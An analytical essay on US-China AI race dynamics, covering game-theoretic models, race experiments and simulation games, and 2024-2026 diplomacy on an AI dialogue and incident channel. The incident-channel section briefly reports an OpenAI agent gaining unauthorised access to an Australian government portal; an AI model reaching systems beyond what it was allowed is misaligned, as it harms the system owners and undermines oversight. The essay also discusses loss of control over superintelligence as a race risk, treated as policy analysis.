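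Some conflicts reinforce themselves even when neither side misunderstands the other. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception, and use "security dilemma" for those in which states compete because they really are insecure. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* links the two more closely, treating the dilemma as the rational basis of the spiral. The distinction is useful for AI because better information could stop a race that began with a mistake, but might not stop one in which both governments correctly saw that falling behind was dangerous.

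### A two-player example

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race for AGI or hold back. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and the American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries like it best when neither races. But if the United States holds back and China races, the United States gets nothing. Let p be the probability that China holds back. The average American payoffs are then:

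Holding back: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

Racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Holding back is worth 4p to Washington and racing is worth p + 2, where p is the chance, in Washington's view, that China will hold back. Restraint is therefore better only if p is greater than two thirds. At 80 per cent, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. At 50 per cent, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so Washington races even though it would prefer that neither side did.

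Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay in position, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. They would all rather have the stag, but each will wait for it only if confident enough that the others will too.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Racing is now worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, while holding back is still worth 4p. Holding back would be better only if p were above 2, and a probability can't be above 1, so racing is better whatever China does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back.

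Two cautious countries can also end up racing because they misjudge each other. Suppose racing alone is worth 3 to each of them, but each thinks it is worth 5 to the other. Each then expects the other to race, so both race, and each sees the other's behaviour as confirmation. This can happen even if they are unsure. If Washington thought there was a 40 per cent chance that Beijing valued racing alone at 5, it could put the chance of Chinese restraint no higher than 60 per cent, which is below the two thirds it needs to hold back itself. Washington might also judge Beijing correctly but worry that Beijing had misjudged Washington.

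Jervis adds that voicing such suspicions makes them more likely to come true, because a hunter who hears that the others doubt him has less reason to stay at his post. He also found a real case of this reasoning in a 1903 British army memo on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo recommended building after comparing what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but it never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

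Jervis puts the most weight on the danger of holding back alone. If the payoff for doing so were 1 instead of 0 in the original example, a country would need only a one-half probability that its rival would also hold back, rather than two thirds, to justify restraint. A country that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Americans disagreed about whether they could survive this when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the weapon first.

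### What the example leaves out

The example has two players who each choose once, but real governments can speed up gradually and change their minds, and private companies do most of the AI development. When a game repeats, a player can punish cheating in the next round, which makes cooperation easier even in a prisoner's dilemma. But punishment may come too late if nobody notices the cheating at first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that agree to slow down but can keep new capabilities private for a while. A longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rivals respond, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. AI companies do keep models private for months, so this is a serious obstacle to cooperation.

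The example also leaves out any disaster that would hurt both countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes one, a loss of control over superintelligence, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the shared harm is great enough, a purely selfish government could prefer a moratorium. In the table above, this would be like cutting the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to −1, which would make holding back better even against a rival certain to race. But a rival that raced alone and lost control could still harm everyone, so the payoff for holding back alone should fall as well.

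### When knowing more about a rival is dangerous

The US and China could be less safe if they knew more about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found this effect in a model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

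A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill decides who wins and the less a team can gain by skimping on safety.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 2, e = 0.5 | μ = 0.5, e = 1 | μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
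|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% | 83% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 23% | 83% | 67% |

In every column, the teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, since it would probably lose the race by being cautious. If both capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a rival close behind takes few precautions. More information makes the teams less safe except when enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the last column, where they are safer if they know both capabilities than if each knows only its own.

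This result is about capabilities, so it isn't a reason for Washington to avoid learning what Beijing wants. The cautious countries in the earlier example raced because they misjudged each other's aims, so the truth would have helped them. A report that China is only two months behind could make American labs more reckless, while good evidence that China isn't trying to build AGI first could make them less so. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team races and that the first AI settles the contest, so their model describes the dangers of a race but doesn't show that the US and China are in one.

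Experiments offer some evidence that people respond to a rival's risks by taking more risks themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people, who chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

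The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people who liked risk would make more unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. However, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after an opponent had done so. Players who were ahead also tended to be more careful, but this effect was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis, so the paper's title slightly overstates the finding. Another experiment would have to confirm both patterns, because the researchers looked for them only after their predictions had failed. The players also risked only their own winnings.

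### What happened in 43 simulated races

"Intelligence Rising" is a role-playing game about AI in which teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. On each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions and divides its researchers and computing power among projects, openly or in secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with the help of dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

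The companies usually raced, and often told governments that safety was important while neglecting it themselves. In many games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, but at least one party usually cheated. In almost every game, facilitators gave the winning team the option of delaying its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, and no team took it. The best results came when the players recognised the problem early, built trust over several years and agreed on strict compliance checks.

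These games are much better at showing how a race could go wrong than at showing how likely it is. Some of the racing came from the rules, because the designers gave the teams victory conditions and built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. The three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves, and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most of the players already knew a good deal about AI, and many came from circles that worry about its dangers.

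None of the in-person games took place in China, so most of the people who played China's leaders were probably outsiders imagining how those leaders think. The perspective-taking experiments suggest that this is a poor way to find out. The facilitators noticed that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

### Three risks of racing

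*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) argues that the United States should avoid provoking a race. It says a country that races risks being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of its own AI.

The simplest of these arguments against racing is that the United States might be overtaken, since at most one country can win. It is also the weakest, because a country that holds back can be overtaken too, and probably more easily.

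A race could lead to war in several ways. Armed forces would automate more quickly, perhaps automating even decisions about nuclear weapons, and leaders would have less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each government might expect to win a war. If one country's AI began to improve itself rapidly, the other might attack before its own position became hopeless. Rendall and colleagues admit that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that seem harmless. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

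Loss of control is the most important of the three because it would ruin the winner as well as the loser. Building an AGI that reliably does what people intend is slower and harder than building one without regard to safety. A race would therefore leave less time for safety research, draw money and people away from it, and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate. Officials might knowingly accept a considerable chance of disaster if they thought losing to the other side was just as bad. Armstrong's model assumes the two are equally bad when enmity is at its maximum. How much weight this risk deserves depends on how hard it is to control a superintelligence, which experts disagree widely about.

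The paper claims that only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. That is fair for official statements but less true of China as a whole, where Hu Xiaofeng has warned about falling behind in military AI and a DeepSeek engineer has written of an arms race. Beijing could therefore adopt an idea that people in China have already voiced.

Rendall and colleagues also reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and make its AI safe. Armstrong's model supports this, since a leader in it takes more precautions when further ahead. But the plan also requires China to let the United States pull ahead without attacking, and then to accept American terms. The United States would also have to use its lead to work on safety, which they think the Trump administration has shown little interest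 in doing. The administration's record is a bit more mixed, since it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

### Is Washington playing the wrong game?

Alvin Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society, he argues that AI has no finish line and that leads in software soon disappear. He says Washington treats the competition as a prisoner's dilemma played only once, even though the two countries can watch each other, talk, and respond over many rounds. He therefore recommends starting with cooperation and then copying whatever the other side does, a strategy called tit-for-tat.

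He compares the competition to a stag hunt in which the United States is chasing superintelligence, the stag, on its own. China is collecting hares, by which he means the everyday benefits of AI in factories, hospitals and developing countries. He wants both countries to concentrate on hares for now and hunt the stag together once they know how to manage the risks.

The comparison does not quite work, because a lone hunter in Rousseau's story cannot catch the stag, while a single country may well be able to build superintelligence. It takes both countries to avoid a dangerous race to build it. Tit-for-tat also depends on each side seeing what the other has done, which is difficult when AI labs make progress in secret. Graylin puts China only two or three months behind, a much shorter lag than the American government's testers found.

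His arguments that the two countries want different things and that shutting China out now leaves the United States with less to bargain with later are stronger. He accepts that the competition is real and that the national security part of it resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He also concedes that some export controls could gain time if there were a direct conflict.

### What if China races anyway?

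If China is going to race whatever the United States does, American restraint would just let it get ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this as a formula for a country's security:

U = m₁ − ψm₂

Here m₁ is the country's own AI capability, m₂ is its rival's, and ψ measures how much the rivalry matters. A country that slows down while its rival keeps going becomes less secure. Many defence planners probably think this way. But the formula leaves out accidents, so it cannot show that the extra security is worth the extra danger.

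Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a fair account of the case for racing before they reject it. The case rests on four assumptions:

- Companies or governments could build AGI soon.
- Whoever controlled AGI while its rivals had none would gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Another country is racing or is likely to start.

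Supporters of racing also point out that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so it would help more people if it arrived sooner. Some argue that slowing AI down would do little for safety, because researchers learn most about controlling powerful systems by studying them.

The fourth assumption could hold even if China is not racing today. As AI improves, its military and economic value will become more obvious, and Beijing could then decide to race. If the United States had held back, it might by then have lost its lead and the bargaining power that comes with it. This is the best argument for racing, because evidence about China's current plans cannot refute it.

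Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race. They argue that no country can be certain of this, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Their payoff table supports their case less than they suggest. A country gets 3 if both hold back or if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. So their conclusion depends on the claim that restraint changes the rival's behaviour.

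That claim can change which choice is better. Take the harsher version of the earlier example, in which racing alone is worth 5. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that China will hold back if the United States does, but only a 20 per cent chance if the United States races. Holding back is then worth 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, and racing is worth 5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6. If American policy made no difference to China's choice, racing would be better. People who accept the same payoffs can therefore disagree about whether to race because they expect different responses from Beijing.

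Beijing responds to American policy, but not always by copying it. Its 2017 AI plan followed two White House reports. But when Washington loosened its chip controls, Beijing limited imports instead of taking advantage of the concession.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence as an alternative to racing. Under their idea of "mutual assured AI malfunction", each country would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time. But if companies became good at keeping saboteurs out, missile strikes might be the only threat left, and a mistake about what was happening inside a data centre could start a war. Better algorithms and hardware would also eventually let countries build powerful AI without such large and visible data centres.

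### Which mistake would be worse?

The United States could race against a China that would have held back, or hold back while China races. In the original example, either mistake leaves the United States 2 worse off. If American racing provokes China, both countries get 2 instead of 4. If the United States holds back while China races, it gets 0 instead of 2. We can't use invented numbers to judge which mistake is worse in reality, so it is more useful to ask which would be easier to correct.

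| | China would hold back if America did | China will race regardless |
|---|---|---|
| **US races** | An avoidable race, with more risk of war and loss of control | America may keep its lead, but the same risks remain |
| **US holds back** | Both countries have more time for safety | America may lose its lead and its bargaining power |

Mistaken restraint would be fairly easy to correct if AI keeps improving gradually. The United States leads in models and compute, so its companies would probably have time to speed up again if Beijing began to race. They might not have time if recursive self-improvement took only weeks, or if China hid its progress well. In either case, the United States could permanently lose its lead by holding back for a few months.

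Racing by mistake is harder to undo than holding back by mistake. Once China's leaders had decided that the United States was seeking permanent dominance, they might see a change of tone in Washington as a trick. Nobody could undo a nuclear war or regain control of an AI powerful enough to prevent it. The case for restraint is therefore strongest if AI is hard to control and improves slowly enough for a country to catch up, while the case for racing is strongest if AI is easy to control and a short lead is decisive. If AI is both hard to control and quick to improve itself, either mistake could be permanent.

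China faces the same choice with less compute and a smaller margin for error, so by Jervis's reasoning it should be quicker to react to signs that the United States is racing. Some of those signs are only words, such as the White House's "race for Super Intelligence", and the United States could change them without giving up any chips.

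## What have the two governments been able to agree on?

By the end of 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. American officials say the two countries have also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of the published texts limits how powerful AI may become or lets either country check what the other is building.

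The talks test whether the two governments understand each other. If they do, they should mean the same thing by the words they agree on, and each should respond to what the other actually fears. Promises to talk are easy to make, so they are weaker evidence of understanding than a change in behaviour.

### The talks of 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping put AI on the agenda at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. In August the two governments were still discussing how to carry out the Woodside commitments on "AI safety and risk", according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

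Biden and Xi got further in November 2024, two months before Biden left office. Meeting in Lima, they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was narrow and included no means of verification, and neither country was known to want AI to make that decision.

### The Washington summit, line by line

In September 2026 the two governments discussed AI again, this time as part of their trade talks. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the discussion in New York a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry said any follow-up would also go through the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He are more senior than the diplomats and security officials who ran the Geneva meeting, but linking AI to trade could allow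 the next quarrel over tariffs to disrupt the AI talks.

Trump and Xi sounded friendlier about AI at the White House on 24 September than their governments had weeks earlier. Trump had called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, and Beijing had dismissed them as a ploy to give America one. At the White House, according to Sputnik's Chinese service, Xi said that the two countries should develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that humans must keep control of AI. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking.

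Each government then published its own list of results. The table compares what they wrote in English about AI, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The last row comes from news reports on the American list and from Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the talks | The countries "established" a dialogue | The countries agreed on "the establishment" of a dialogue |
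| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |

The two governments' wording in the first five rows is so similar that officials probably negotiated it together. They were less careful to match elsewhere. For example, the Americans wrote that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, while the Chinese wrote that Iran should keep its commitment not to develop one.

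The clearest disagreement is over the name "Super Intelligence", which Trump had recently chosen for AI in general. China's foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance to the U.S. position and respects the U.S. formulation", according to *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). This politely acknowledges the term without adopting it, and the ministry used "artificial intelligence" in the same statement. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, was still using 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for AI, on 16 November. Either the White House mistook politeness for agreement, or Xi agreed in private to something his officials did not carry out.

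The ambiguity of the term "SI" has done no harm so far, because both governments use it to mean AI in general. But an urgent American message about an "SI incident" could alarm a Chinese official who understood the term as the technology industry uses it.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but Bessent gave the details on CNBC the next day. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent counted the agreement on military AI among the trip's main achievements and said that competition between the two countries would not affect it.

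Bessent described the agreement in two ways that do not quite match. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later spoke of launching a "major military operation". The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Drones are also where both armed forces are most likely to want autonomy.

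The word "involved" is just as vague, since it could mean that a person approves every strike, watches a system and stops it if necessary, or simply gives it a goal and switches it on. The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons required only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so the American armed forces could perhaps keep the new promise without changing anything. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

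The Shenzhen promise is broader than the Lima one because it goes beyond nuclear weapons, but it is less firm. The Lima promise appeared in an official American record of the meeting, while the best source for the Shenzhen promise is what Treasury Secretary Bessent said on television. China's public record of the meeting is much shorter, and Bessent's wording should not be taken as Beijing's until a Chinese text confirms it.

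It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue promised for November took place. In September, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the promise to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, both governments could say they kept it, since Trump and Xi evidently discussed military AI there. But a conversation between two presidents is a poor substitute for a working meeting of specialists, and by early December there was no clear public sign that specialists had met.

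### What would happen if someone used the channel?

In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If a similar agent accidentally broke into a Chinese ministry's computers, the two governments would have to settle several questions that their texts leave open before the channel could help.

The two governments would first have to decide whether the break-in counted as an incident. At the talks in New York, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The published texts don't limit incidents to those that threaten national security. The Chinese text uses the word 事件, which can cover deliberate acts as well as accidents, so a cyberattack by criminals using a Chinese model might qualify.

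Washington would then have to find out what had happened. A private company would probably know first, and the texts do not require companies to tell their governments anything. The texts also name no office in either capital to make or answer the call. Bessent and He led the talks, but a finance official may not be the best person to explain a break-in.

A channel also fails if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. The two militaries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but neither government has said how it would fit with the AI channel, even though an accident with a military drone could fall under either.

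The hardest question is how much to disclose. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what the two countries would have to tell each other. To persuade Beijing that the break-in was an accident, Washington might have to explain which model was responsible and how it got in. That would help the Chinese repair the damage, but it would also teach them a way of breaking into computers. If Washington withheld the details, Beijing would have less reason to believe its account.

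### Does the channel matter?

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs. Analysts still thought it important because it created working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. Beijing called the AI dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

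Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. It would be most valuable in the case Xiao Qian fears, when a malfunction looks like an attack. Even a vague arrangement could help then, if officials on both sides already knew each other. It would also serve both countries' interests without either having to trust the other's long-term aims.

Recent history supports the sceptics. Biden and Xi also promised to talk about AI, and the talks led to one known meeting of officials and a sentence about nuclear weapons. Neither country has given up anything in the new agreements. Bessent praised the Shenzhen agreement, but said in the same interview that American labs had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The channel could make an accident less dangerous, but it does little to reassure either country that the other will hold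 back, and mutual restraint would require that reassurance.

The two governments also disagree about what the talks are for. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. China wants an international organisation for AI, and Mao objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" (封闭排他的小圈子) when asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Beijing may see the dialogue as a first step towards shared rules, while Washington sees it as a way to manage emergencies without such rules.

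On this evidence, the two governments understand each other fairly well about accidents, which neither wants. They have shown much less understanding of each other's main grievances, which include the chip controls for Beijing and cyberattacks that use Chinese models for Washington.

### Why did China change its mind about climate change?

Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks American negotiators can learn from how Beijing handled climate change, on which it resisted foreign pressure for years and then acted for its own reasons. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) argues that China's leaders will act on the large-scale risks of AI when they see them as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand.

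China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988, but for years it opposed binding limits on its emissions. Its economy was growing so fast that peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 per cent. Chinese leaders argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should pay more to solve it. Some commentators went further, alleging a "low-carbon conspiracy" (低碳阴谋) in which the West was using climate change to hold China back. The *Global Times* made a similar accusation about American calls to slow down AI.

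Chan places the turning point in the mid-2000s. Twelve Chinese government agencies spent four years studying how climate change would affect China, and in 2006 they reported that worsening droughts were already threatening its ecosystems and food supply. In 2011 Beijing made clean technology a central part of its Five-Year Plan, and talk of a conspiracy faded, possibly in part because of censorship.

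One objection is that China wanted solar panels and electric cars because it imports so much oil and gas. Chan replies that a country concerned only with energy security would not try to move away from coal, which China has in abundance. This is a good point but not decisive, because coal also filled Chinese cities with smog and China has kept building coal-fired power stations. Chan also has to account for the delay between Beijing recognising the danger at home and accepting foreign terms. In 2007, a year after the domestic report, President Hu Jintao was still saying that developed countries should cut their emissions first.

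Chan says that until recently Chinese policymakers worried more about deepfakes and the labelling of AI content than about cyberattacks, biological weapons or AI systems escaping human control. He thinks they can take these larger dangers seriously without believing that superintelligence is near. That makes the task easier for American negotiators, who would not have to persuade Beijing that it is. The warning in *Qiushi* in November suggests that some people in the party are already arguing for taking these dangers seriously.

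If Chan is right, American negotiators should spend less effort on asking Beijing to sign agreements and more on helping Chinese experts make the case themselves. They could share evidence of how criminals might use AI against Chinese hospitals, banks or power grids, and encourage Beijing to carry out its own national assessment. They should also keep safety proposals separate from chip controls, because a Chinese official who receives both from the same American has good reason to suspect that the proposals serve the controls. They should expect China to describe any new rules as its own idea, and let it take the credit.

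Washington doesn't like foreign demands either, as Kratsios's remarks show. Chinese negotiators might do better by talking about attacks on American companies than by inviting Trump to join a global organisation.

The comparison with climate policy has limits. When China's scientists wrote their report, droughts had already done damage that they could measure. With an AI that escaped human control, such a warning might never come, or might come too late. China also took more than twenty years to get from the climate panel to the 2011 plan, while the best AI models change within months.

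Beijing had a further reason to cut emissions because Chinese companies could sell clean technology to the world. Safer AI may have customers too, but some precautions would slow down an industry that Beijing is trying to expand. Military rivalry makes agreement on AI harder still. China loses little military strength by replacing a coal plant with wind turbines, and foreigners can estimate its emissions from outside. If it held back its most powerful AI models, it would lose more military strength, and foreigners could not tell from outside whether it had done so.

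Even if Beijing makes AI safety a domestic priority, it may focus on different dangers than Washington does. A campaign that began with the state security minister's worries about social stability could tighten censorship of chatbots and do very little about cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. American negotiators would have to find dangers that both governments fear, and attacks by criminals or terrorists using AI are probably the best place to start.
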